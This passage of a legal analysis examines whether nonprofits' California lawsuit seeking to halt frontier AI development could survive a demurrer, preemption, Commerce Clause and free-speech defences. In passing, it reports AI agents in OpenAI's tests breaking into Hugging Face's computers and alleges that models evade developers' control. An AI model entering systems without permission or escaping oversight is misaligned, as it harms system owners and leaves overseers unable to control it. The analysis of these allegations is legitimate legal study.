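The AI companies could try to avoid this by saying nothing about standing, but federal trial and appeals courts must check their own jurisdiction even if neither side raises it. If the companies removed the case, litigated for two years and won, the Ninth Circuit could still throw out the judgment and return the case to state court. They could be reasonably sure of keeping the case in federal court only if at least one nonprofit had a more direct injury, such as a repair bill after a break-in. But evidence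 of such an injury would also make it harder to defeat the nonprofits' standing under the UCL.

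## Whether the complaint states a claim under California law

The nonprofits have a plausible argument that break-ins by AI agents are a public nuisance, and a much weaker argument that building a more capable model is one. They put both into a single claim under the UCL, so the weak argument could survive a demurrer because of the plausible one, at least in OpenAI's case. Press coverage through early December 2026 reported no legal argument from any defendant, so the objections below are ones the companies could raise.

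### What a demurrer decides

A judge deciding a demurrer accepts the facts a plaintiff properly alleges but not the plaintiff's "contentions, deductions or conclusions of fact or law", as the California Supreme Court said in *Blank v. Kirwan* (1985). The judge in this case must therefore accept that OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's computers, but need not accept that anything the companies did was unlawful.

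Some allegations are harder to classify, such as Platkin LLP's claim that the defendants know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". The claim is sweeping, but experts could prove or disprove it, so a judge would probably treat it as a fact for now. Hetzscholdt objected within a day of the filing that incomplete understanding is not the same as lack of control, but that objection would then have to wait until the court considers evidence.

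A defendant cannot use a demurrer to remove only part of a cause of action or only one of the requested remedies. The nonprofits pleaded one cause of action, so a company would have to show that none of the five practices supports it. But a defendant can also file a motion to strike, which removes improper passages from a complaint. In *PH II v. Superior Court* (1995), the Court of Appeal let defendants use this motion against a legally invalid portion of a larger claim. OpenAI could therefore lose its demurrer because of the July break-in and still ask the judge to strike the request for a freeze. Google and Meta have a better chance of getting the whole case against them dismissed, because the opening pages of the complaint don't connect them to any specific incident.

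To get the order they want, the nonprofits need something like these premises:

1. A court can enjoin a business practice under the UCL if it violates another law.
2. Developing ever more capable AI that nobody can reliably control is a public nuisance, and so violates another law.
3. Private groups can enforce nuisance law through the UCL.
4. Even if the companies broke no other law, what they are doing is "unfair".
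5. A court can act before the worst harm happens.
6. Lawmakers have not permitted the practice, and a judge does not have to leave the matter to them.

The nonprofits could lose the whole nuisance argument and still rely on unfairness. They cannot do without the last two premises on any theory.

### Which laws the nonprofits borrow

It is well settled that the UCL borrows other laws. The California Supreme Court applied this rule broadly in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), where a private group sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children. The court let the group sue under the UCL even though it relied on a criminal statute that private people have no right to enforce. Proposition 64 later changed who may bring a UCL case, but it did not change the borrowing rule.

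Borrowing is easiest when a statute already prohibits the exact conduct. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, California Attorney General Bonta and San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu accuse several defendants of unlawfully distributing computer code for 3D-printed guns, citing two Civil Code sections on that subject. If they prove the alleged conduct, they will have little left to argue about unlawfulness under the UCL.

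Other plaintiffs have had to extend an old law to cover a new product. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) described a suit in which the plaintiffs say ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence. The firm called the consumer claim "unconventional" and the case's theories "untested".

The nonprofits are also stretching a law, but theirs, public nuisance, is much broader. It is the only borrowed law that news reports on the complaint identify. Maintaining a public nuisance is a misdemeanour under section 372 of the Penal Code, so the companies would struggle to argue that a business cannot violate this kind of law.

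Computer-crime law looks like a better fit for the break-ins, but its intent requirement is a problem. Section 502 of the Penal Code punishes a person who knowingly enters a computer without permission, and nobody has alleged that an OpenAI employee decided to enter Hugging Face's systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues that the agents themselves cannot at present break the law either, because the law imposes duties on persons and AI agents are not persons.

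The comparison with cows helps the nonprofits. Under an old common-law rule, a farmer pays for the crops that straying cattle trample, even though the cattle broke no law. Nuisance works in a similar way, since the judge looks at the condition somebody created and does not need to find the AI system itself at fault. California also passed Assembly Bill 316 in 2025, which bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

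Section 502 also covers anyone who knowingly provides a means of unlawful access. OpenAI knew that its models were skilled at hacking, because it was testing them for that skill. But knowing that a system could break into a stranger's computer is different from knowingly providing it for that purpose, and a court would probably read a criminal statute narrowly.

None of this makes it unlawful to train a model. No computer-crime statute applies to a model before it has done anything, and California has not banned models above a certain level of capability. The nonprofits therefore have to argue that developing the models is itself a nuisance.

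### What counts as a public nuisance

Injury to health and obstruction of property count as nuisances under section 3479 of the Civil Code when they interfere with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community, or a considerable number of people, at the same time, even if some suffer much more than others.

Almost every business bothers someone, so courts have limited what counts as a public nuisance. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court upheld an order barring gang members from gathering in public in a San Jose neighbourhood. The court said that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and that a judge decides whether it is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the activity's social value. The defendant's conduct must also be a substantial cause of the harm.

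The attack on Hugging Face interfered with property because strangers' software ran on the company's systems for more than two days. The companies could object that one hacked platform is not a community, but many developers depend on Hugging Face, and there were other targets. The California Attorney General argues more broadly in his own suit that no one using an internet-connected computer should have to bear the cost of protection against unsafe experiments. On that reasoning, a series of private intrusions is a danger shared by the public. This argument is reasonable, but it applies to unsafe experiments, not to stronger models as such.

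### Lead paint and the limits of nuisance law

The best precedent for the nonprofits is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017). Ten California cities and counties sued paint companies over lead paint that had been poisoning children in old houses. After a trial without a jury, the judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and removing the hazard. The Court of Appeal upheld the companies' liability but limited that liability to houses built before 1951. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

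The paint companies argued that they had only sold a product that was legal at the time. The court answered that they were liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it would harm children there, not for making or selling it. In an earlier appeal in the same litigation, *County of Santa Clara v. Atlantic Richfield* (2006), the court had revived the nuisance claim after a trial judge dismissed it, so the case is also useful against a demurrer.

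Knowledge of the danger is where the nonprofits' complaint is strongest. They hardly need internal memos when Altman has said in public that he "prep[s] for survival", partly in case AI attacks people. The rest of the comparison is less comfortable for them:

- By the time of the lead paint trial, doctors had documented the poisoning for decades. The catastrophe that the nonprofits fear has not happened.
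- The paint companies recommended the very use that caused the harm. AI developers recommend their models for writing code and answering questions, and none of them advertises a model that escapes.
- The court ordered companies to clean up an existing hazard. It did not have to decide whether they could invent a better paint.

The nonprofits can cite *People v. Gold Run Ditch and Mining Co.* (1884) as an example of an order that stopped an industry. Hydraulic miners were washing hillsides into California's rivers, which buried farmland downstream and worsened floods. The company argued that mining was lawful and valuable, but the California Supreme Court held that it was still a public nuisance. Hydraulic mining largely collapsed as a result, so a judge can make a lucrative business unworkable. However, the court was stopping the dumping of debris, and its reasoning posed little threat to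 a miner who could keep the debris out of the rivers. The equivalent for AI would be an order to contain the agents.

Other courts have refused to let plaintiffs use nuisance law in place of product liability law. In *City of San Diego v. U.S. Gypsum* (1994), the Court of Appeal rejected a city's nuisance claim against companies that had made asbestos building materials, because the claim was essentially about a defective product. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2021 when it overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because a manufacturer does not control its product after selling it.

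That reason does not help the AI companies much in the July incident. OpenAI had not sold the agents to anybody. It was running them in its own tests, on its own systems, and could have switched them off. The nonprofits' position is awkward, because they also allege that the companies cannot control their models. They would presumably answer that a company can be responsible for a system because it owns and powers it, even if it cannot predict what the system will do. The companies' argument is much stronger for a model that a customer misuses, and stronger still for one whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are free to download.

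The companies would also cite *In re Firearm Cases* (2005), probably the closest California decision. Cities and counties sued gun manufacturers for public nuisance and under the UCL, as the nonprofits do, alleging that careless distribution was supplying criminals. The Court of Appeal ruled for the manufacturers because the plaintiffs had no evidence connecting particular sales practices to guns in criminals' hands. The nonprofits would need the same kind of evidence against each developer. However, the manufacturers won on the evidence after years of litigation, not on a demurrer.

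Where Court of Appeal decisions really conflict, the trial judge in San Francisco may choose which to follow. The judge would probably start with the lead paint decision because it is newer and deals directly with nuisance claims over products.

### Whether private groups can bring the claim

Public officials brought the lead paint, mining and gun cases. Section 3493 of the Civil Code lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only "if it is specially injurious to himself, but not otherwise". The injury must usually differ in kind from the public's. If a factory blocks a river, a boater who has to turn around suffers the same injury as the rest of the public, but a fisherman who loses a livelihood may have a special one. The rule stops thousands of people from suing over one problem and leaves most public nuisances to elected officials, who can weigh the consequences of closing the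 factory.

*Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994) shows how strict the special-injury requirement can be. Owners of a business park near an airport sued over jet fuel tanks that they feared would explode. The Court of Appeal found no special injury, even though the owners worked next to the tanks. The nonprofits fear a disaster that would hit everyone on Earth, which is even further from a special injury.

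No court has decided the merits of a public nuisance claim against an AI developer. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* set out a Hawaii resident's claim, but the resident lost on standing before a judge considered it.

To get around section 3493, the nonprofits would argue that they are suing for unfair competition under the UCL, not for nuisance. A UCL plaintiff can borrow a law without having the right to enforce it directly. The supermarket case supports them, as does *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), in which the California Supreme Court let customers borrow a federal law on savings accounts even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under it.

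However, the same court has said repeatedly that plaintiffs cannot use the UCL to get around a law that bars their suit. To count as a bar, the law must forbid private people to sue, rather than merely give them no right to do so. "But not otherwise" sounds a lot like such a prohibition. The nonprofits could reply that those words limit only "an action for a public nuisance" and do not mention the UCL, which has its own rule on who may sue.

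The California Supreme Court does not appear to have settled this question, and either reading seems reasonable. As a fallback, the nonprofits can argue that losing staff time is a different kind of injury from living under a general threat. A judge may be reluctant to accept that argument, because any campaign group could then create its own special injury by campaigning, and section 3493 would restrict very little. The special injury requirement may be the companies' simplest way to defeat the nuisance theory early, since the judge could rule on it without forming any view about AI.

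### The competing tests for an unfair practice

If the nuisance claim fails, the nonprofits can still argue that the practice is "unfair". The California Supreme Court has defined the word only for disputes between competitors. In other cases, the lower courts use at least three tests, and the Supreme Court noted the disagreement in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) without resolving it.

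| Test | What the judge decides | Main difficulty for the nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Whether the harm to the victims outweighs the usefulness of the practice | AI's benefits are large and already here |
| Tethering | Whether the practice offends a public policy found in a specific law | No law sets a policy against more capable AI |
| Federal Trade Commission test | Whether consumers suffer a substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Many potential victims are not consumers of the product |

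The balancing test suits the nonprofits best at this stage because a judge can rarely weigh harm against usefulness without evidence, so a claim under it often survives a demurrer. But the test is vague, which leaves it open to challenge. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court criticized older definitions of unfairness as too "amorphous" and said they gave businesses too little guidance. An AI company could likewise object that it has to guess whether a judge will someday find its research worth the risk.

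The tethering test is harder to meet. For the break-ins, the nonprofits could point to the policy behind the computer-crime law, and it would matter less that no employee had the criminal intent the statute requires. For the freeze, the best policy to cite may be the one behind California's AI safety law, SB 53. In passing it, legislators expressed concern that without careful diligence and reasonable precaution, advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which are very close to the risks the nonprofits list. But the law's policy is that companies should build AI carefully, not that they should stop, so the nonprofits would have to persuade the judge that, given what the companies know, there is no careful way to build it yet.

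The third requirement of the federal test is again the hard one to meet, because it also involves weighing benefits. The avoidance requirement is easy to meet, because a patient whose records are in a government health database cannot do anything to avoid someone else's AI agent.

### How certain the harm must be

A court can sometimes act before an injury occurs. The UCL covers proposed practices, and judges have long had the power to stop a threatened nuisance, though they have been wary of using it based on fear alone. The business park owners in the jet fuel case also lost on this point, because the Court of Appeal did not accept fear of a future explosion as a private nuisance.

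An Illinois case is more useful to the nonprofits. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company with government permits was burying toxic chemicals in a landfill above an abandoned coal mine. Experts testified that the ground could sink and that the chemicals could leak or explode. The Illinois Supreme Court considered serious harm highly probable, so it ordered the site closed and the waste removed without waiting for that harm to occur. Justice Howard Ryan agreed but wanted courts to accept a lower probability if the possible harm was severe enough.

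Ryan's rule is more or less what the nonprofits need. The break-ins have already happened, so a judge only has to estimate how likely they are to recur, and dozens of reported incidents make that fairly easy. For the catastrophe, there is a chief executive's numerical estimate, and it is not obvious what a court should do with it.

Amodei did not tie his 25% estimate to a date, to Anthropic's next model or to one kind of disaster. According to Platkin LLP, the threat he describes includes a large-scale biological attack, which would probably involve a human attacker and not only a loss of control. Altman said "most likely" without giving a figure. The California Attorney General quotes a newer and more specific warning from current and former OpenAI employees, who see "a meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", though the warning does not quantify that risk.

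The number also doesn't measure how much the order would reduce the risk, which is what a judge needs to know. Suppose, for illustration, that the true chance of catastrophe is 25%, and that a freeze on these five developers would lower it only to 22% because developers elsewhere would carry on. If the catastrophe is the death of eight billion people, that three-point reduction would save 240 million lives in expectation, which far outweighs any benefit a company could cite against the order.

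That calculation may be the best argument in the case, or it may be flawed. Even a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction comes to 8,000 expected deaths, so a plaintiff could use the same reasoning to stop many other kinds of research. Courts avoid this by requiring evidence of how the harm would happen, not just its probability multiplied by its size. The nonprofits say it would happen because models already evade control and the companies plan to have such models build their successors. The main factual question in the lawsuit is probably whether the July break-in is a small version of the catastrophe or a different kind of event.

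Published legal commentary leans against the nonprofits. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* addresses almost the same question, whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster before it happens, and its headline gives the lawyers' answer as "Not So Fast". Hetzscholdt, who is sympathetic to much of the complaint, calls its claims about existential threats speculative. He thinks the plaintiffs have shown real problems of control but that their case for this injunction is "considerably more difficult".

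### SB 53 and the safe harbour

In *Cel-Tech*, other businesses sued a mobile phone company under the UCL for selling handsets below cost to win subscribers. The California Supreme Court said that courts cannot use the UCL to override the Legislature when it has permitted certain conduct, or has considered a situation and concluded that nobody should be able to sue. Lawyers now call this limit the safe harbour. The court added that a law does not permit conduct merely by failing to prohibit it, just as the law against robbery does not make murder lawful.

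SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the obvious candidate for a safe harbour. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) summarises it as requiring large AI companies to report safety standards and catastrophic risks. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce those risks, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks from using models internally. Catastrophic risks include the risk that a model evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Only the attorney general can collect the penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

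The companies could argue that legislators considered this danger and chose to require disclosure. Requiring a developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risk before releasing a model makes little sense if releasing the model is illegal anyway. The companies could also cite *Capito v. San Jose Healthcare System* (2024), in which a patient wanted hospitals to give more warning of an emergency room fee. The California Supreme Court refused to use the UCL to add to the detailed disclosure duties that lawmakers had already written.

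This is probably not enough to establish a safe harbour. Those duties don't give developers permission to build anything. Developers don't apply for a licence, and no official approves their models. A rule that drivers must report accidents doesn't permit them to drive dangerously. *Capito* is also easier to distinguish than it looks, because the patient wanted more of what the statutes already regulated, while the nonprofits are not asking for better safety reports.

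Nuisance law has its own version of the defence. Under section 3482 of the Civil Code, nothing done "under the express authority of a statute" can be a nuisance. Courts read "express" strictly. In *Varjabedian v. City of Madera* (1977), the California Supreme Court held that a city's legal authority to run a sewage plant did not by itself authorise the smell that drifted over a family's vineyard. On that reasoning, a duty to report break-ins can hardly count as express authority for them.

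The companies might also cite SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Stronger rules were too controversial to become law, but that does not show that legislators decided to permit the conduct, since a majority of them had voted to prohibit it.

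### Judicial abstention

Even if no statute protects the companies, a judge may decline to act. Injunctions are discretionary, and California courts sometimes refuse to hear UCL cases that would make them regulators. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), residents of a nursing home alleged that it employed fewer nurses than state law required. The Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal on a demurrer because ruling on the case would have required a judge to do a health agency's job and keep checking the staffing at each home.

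This doctrine is a more serious threat to the freeze than SB 53 is. A judge supervising the freeze would have to compare the capabilities of unreleased models at five companies for years, and would in effect be setting American technology policy. The same problem arose in 2025, when the parents of a teenager who died sued OpenAI and sought an injunction that included mandatory age verification for ChatGPT, a much smaller change than a halt on frontier research. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* otherwise praised the complaint as well reasoned, but remarked that this "amounts to public policy".

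The nonprofits' best reply comes from *Klein v. Chevron U.S.A.* (2012), in which drivers complained that they got less energy per gallon in hot weather because gasoline expands. The Court of Appeal would not let the trial judge abstain, because abstention generally makes sense only if someone else can resolve the dispute. No agency decides whether an AI company may train a stronger model, whereas a health department oversees nursing homes.

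The companies would have to identify another body to which the court should defer. They could name the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents by October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. They could also cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which both companies signed on 29 September and which asks companies to commission outside safety checks. But EconoTimes reports that the accord has no mandatory timeline and no sanction, so it would be a weak reason for a court to stand aside. Deferring to the incoming Congress would be easier to justify, though Congress may take a long time to act.

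A judge could also abstain from only part of the case. A judge who found the freeze unmanageable could keep the claim about break-ins and consider a narrower order, such as requiring OpenAI to test hacking agents only on computers with no route to the internet. A court could supervise that order with an outside expert and a few reports a year. The nonprofits have not asked for such an order, and it would give them far less than they sued for.

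## Whether federal law or free speech blocks the claim

Even if California law supports the claim, the companies can argue that federal law or the US Constitution overrides it. As of early December 2026, their preemption argument is weak because Congress has passed no law displacing state AI law, and President Trump's executive orders cannot do so on their own. The Supreme Court has also made it harder to challenge a state rule for affecting business outside the state. The free speech argument is stronger, mainly against the ban on releasing new models and much less against a claim about break-ins. These are all defences, so none would normally move the case to federal court.

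### Statutes that could displace the claim

Courts recognise three kinds of preemption. Express preemption applies when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left the states no room to regulate it. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

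Congress has tried to preempt state AI laws expressly, but none of the proposals has become law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. By that November Republicans were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). After the midterms, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still treated a federal standard as a possibility for the new Congress.

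The June draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It is unclear whether the bar on state laws would end this lawsuit. California's nuisance provisions date from 1872 and do not target AI, but the companies would argue that a court order against training stronger models does target AI development.

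Congress could pass a clearer law, as it did for gun makers in 2005. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act required courts to dismiss many pending lawsuits immediately, and in *Ileto v. Glock* (2009) the Ninth Circuit applied it to nuisance claims under California law. A similar statute for AI developers could end the nonprofits' case even after they won a ruling.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act expressly bars state claims that treat an online service as the publisher of somebody else's content. It fits this case poorly, because the nonprofits complain about systems the companies built themselves and about what the companies' own agents did.

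*Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983) is an unusually close precedent on field preemption. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The Supreme Court upheld that halt, but only because it accepted that the state's purpose was economic. Congress had left nuclear safety to federal regulators, so a halt based on safety would have been invalid. The nonprofits want a halt for safety reasons, so they would probably lose if Congress had passed a law like the Atomic Energy Act for AI. It has not, and no federal statute requires a licence to train a frontier model.

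### The executive orders

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which announced a policy of "minimally burdensome" national rules. In it, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. He also asked two advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws, which would have been unnecessary if the order had already preempted them.

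The Constitution gives federal laws and treaties priority over state law, but a president's policy is neither. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given the president that power. The December order also expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

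Federal agencies can override state law if Congress has given them authority over the subject. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard for AI models, and asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful output. Neither request concerns a freeze. The agencies' authority is also uncertain. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit let California keep its net neutrality law because the FCC had given up its own power to impose such rules, and so could not stop a state from imposing them.

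The administration has mainly targeted other laws, such as Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". A federal proposal in July 2026 singled out that ban even though Colorado had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gives the companies a stronger argument. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers volunteer to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. The companies could argue that the federal government deliberately chose to leave developers free, and that a state court would obstruct that choice by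 stopping them.

*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) is their best precedent for this. A driver injured in a car without an airbag sued Honda for not installing one. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the suit because the Transportation Department had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices while it phased them in.

The nonprofits can answer that the department made its choice in a binding regulation under a statute. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Coast Guard had only decided not to require propeller guards on boats, and the Court allowed a suit over a missing guard. A voluntary AI framework looks more like the Coast Guard's decision than a binding regulation. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court said that federal officials' enforcement priorities do not preempt state law. The June order's priorities do not all favor OpenAI anyway, since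 it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The companies might argue that the voluntary framework is no longer voluntary in practice. A watchdog group has sued the administration for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. If officials do decide which models companies may release, a state freeze would interfere with those decisions. But it would be odd for a court to find that unpublished federal rules override a state's law.

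The companies could also argue that the claim interferes with federal policy on competition with China. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because the law interfered with the president's foreign policy, which included formal agreements with Germany, Austria and France. The nonprofits would point out that the United States has no comparable agreement promising to keep building stronger AI. Staying ahead of a rival country is a policy goal, and almost any state rule that costs a large company money could be said to hinder it.

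Companies can obey both the freeze and federal law, because no federal law requires anyone to build a stronger model. The government could change that by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to prioritise defence contracts. An order to deliver a more capable model for the military would directly contradict the freeze.

### Whether the federal government might step in

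The federal government had made no reported statement about the nonprofits' suit by early December 2026. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News describes only Trump's general support for rapid AI development to stay ahead of countries such as China.

The Justice Department has twice backed xAI, now part of SpaceX, against a state. In April 2026 it joined the company's challenge to Colorado's AI law, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggested this might begin a broader effort to preempt state laws through litigation. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon accused Colorado of coercing "our nation's technological innovators", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In August the department supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk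 in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

Both of those states had passed laws aimed at AI. The nonprofits rely on old, general laws, and no state official is bringing their case, so the task force has no obvious defendant to sue. The department could instead file a statement of interest, which gives a judge the government's views. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 517, allows this in both state and federal courts. The judge would not have to agree with the statement but would probably take claims about national security seriously.

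### Whether one state's court can halt development nationwide

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. Judges have long inferred that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Trump made a version of this argument in his December order, complaining that some state AI laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

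*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) sets the present rule. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law in effect changed how farmers in Iowa and North Carolina raised their animals. The producers argued that a state may not control business elsewhere in this way, but all nine justices rejected that as a general rule. The Court explained that the doctrine's main concern is protectionism, meaning laws that favour a state's own businesses over out-of-state competitors.

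A freeze would do the reverse, because it would hold back four developers based in California while most developers elsewhere carried on.

The companies could still use an older balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a neutral state rule is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The pork producers also lost under this test, but the justices disagreed about why. Five thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden, but one of the five, Justice Barrett, voted against the producers because she thought judges had no way to compare economic costs with moral benefits. A judge would find it at least as difficult to compare lost AI revenue with a lower risk of catastrophe, which probably helps the nonprofits.

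But the freeze would go further than the pork law, which applied only to meat sold in California, so an Iowa farmer could avoid it by selling elsewhere. The nonprofits want an order that would stop Google from training a model in any state and from selling it to a customer in Texas. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish a carmaker in order to change its lawful conduct in other states, and that a court judgment can exceed a state's power just as a statute can. That case was about punitive damages, so it does not settle what an injunction can cover.

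The nonprofits would reply that the companies plan and direct this work in California, and that judges routinely order defendants to stop doing something everywhere. That reply is stronger against the four Californian developers than against SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas and trains its Grok models largely in Tennessee.

SpaceX may be able to defeat the claim without a constitutional argument. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the UCL to unpaid overtime that employees from other states had worked outside California, although Oracle was a Californian company. SpaceX could argue that the UCL doesn't cover training in Tennessee either. The nonprofits would have to show enough wrongful conduct or harm inside California. The other developers could make the same argument about their data centres in other states, but it would be harder if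 their researchers run the training from San Francisco or Mountain View.

A judge could respond by limiting the order to work done and models released in California. The companies would then have a strong incentive to move their research out of the state, and the freeze would achieve little.

### What counts as speech

The First Amendment restricts courts as well as legislatures, so the companies can raise it against an injunction. Whether it applies depends on which part of an AI system the order restricts.

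Chatbot output has the most obvious claim to free speech protection, since it consists of words and pictures. A federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025). Megan Garcia had sued the chatbot company Character Technologies, along with Google, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She said he had become attached to one of the company's chatbots. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. But she let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech.

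The decision helps plaintiffs less than it first appears to. Conway left the question open, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. A judge in San Francisco does not have to follow it. The users' right may also matter more in this case than it did in Florida, because a freeze would keep millions of people from getting models they might want to use.

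xAI had more success in a later case. Minnesota banned tools that create realistic fake nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI sued on free speech grounds in July 2026. On 4 September the trial judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue, and did not address whether xAI was likely to win (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

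That temporary order shows that a free speech challenge can temporarily stop a state AI law, even one with a sympathetic purpose, but it does not establish that AI output is speech. The Minnesota law also restricts what images people can make, while the nonprofits object mainly to what AI systems may do.

The California Supreme Court treated computer code as speech in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), where a man had posted a program for decrypting films. But the court held that a judge could restrict the program for reasons unrelated to its message, as long as the order burdened no more speech than necessary to serve an important interest. The San Francisco judge must follow that decision.

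A model's weights are harder to classify. Like code, they are numbers in a computer file, but a training process sets them and nobody can read them as a message. Meta has published the weights of several models, so it could compare itself to somebody who posts a program online. A company that keeps its weights secret has a weaker claim, because it isn't communicating them to anybody.

Training is one step further from speech. The companies would compare it to buying a printing press, and the Supreme Court has struck down burdens on the means of publishing, including a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). The nonprofits could answer that training is an industrial process and that they object to its physical and digital dangers, whatever the model might later write. A fire inspector can likewise close an unsafe printing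 plant without violating the First Amendment.

The free speech argument is weakest for the break-ins. An AI agent hacks a computer by sending it text commands, as a human hacker does, and courts do not protect words that are part of committing a crime.

### How free speech could limit the order

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that forbid speech before it happens. The Supreme Court reached opposite results in two nuisance cases, and the difference between them is a useful guide.

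In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed a state court order that had permanently shut down a newspaper as a public nuisance for publishing scandalous and defamatory articles. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent officials from closing a bookshop that customers were using for prostitution, because the nuisance law had nothing to do with books.

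The nonprofits therefore need to keep their case focused on what AI systems do. They do this fairly well for hacking and loss of control but have more trouble with biological weapons, which Platkin LLP lists among the catastrophic risks in the complaint. A model that explains how to make a pathogen causes harm through the information it gives, so an order based on that danger would look more like *Near*.

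Such an order may be possible. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The case is a weak precedent for restricting all more capable models, because most of their output would be harmless.

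The White House has made the same argument about speech, saying in a social media post that government oversight of AI models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The companies could quote that post, although it isn't legal authority.

If the judge applied the test from the DVD case, the companies would argue that they could contain their agents better instead. The nonprofits would have to show that no narrower order would work, which depends on the same factual dispute about control as the rest of the case. A company is therefore unlikely to win a complete dismissal on free speech grounds at the demurrer stage. It has a better chance of persuading a judge to reject or narrow the ban on releasing models.

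### The anti-SLAPP motion

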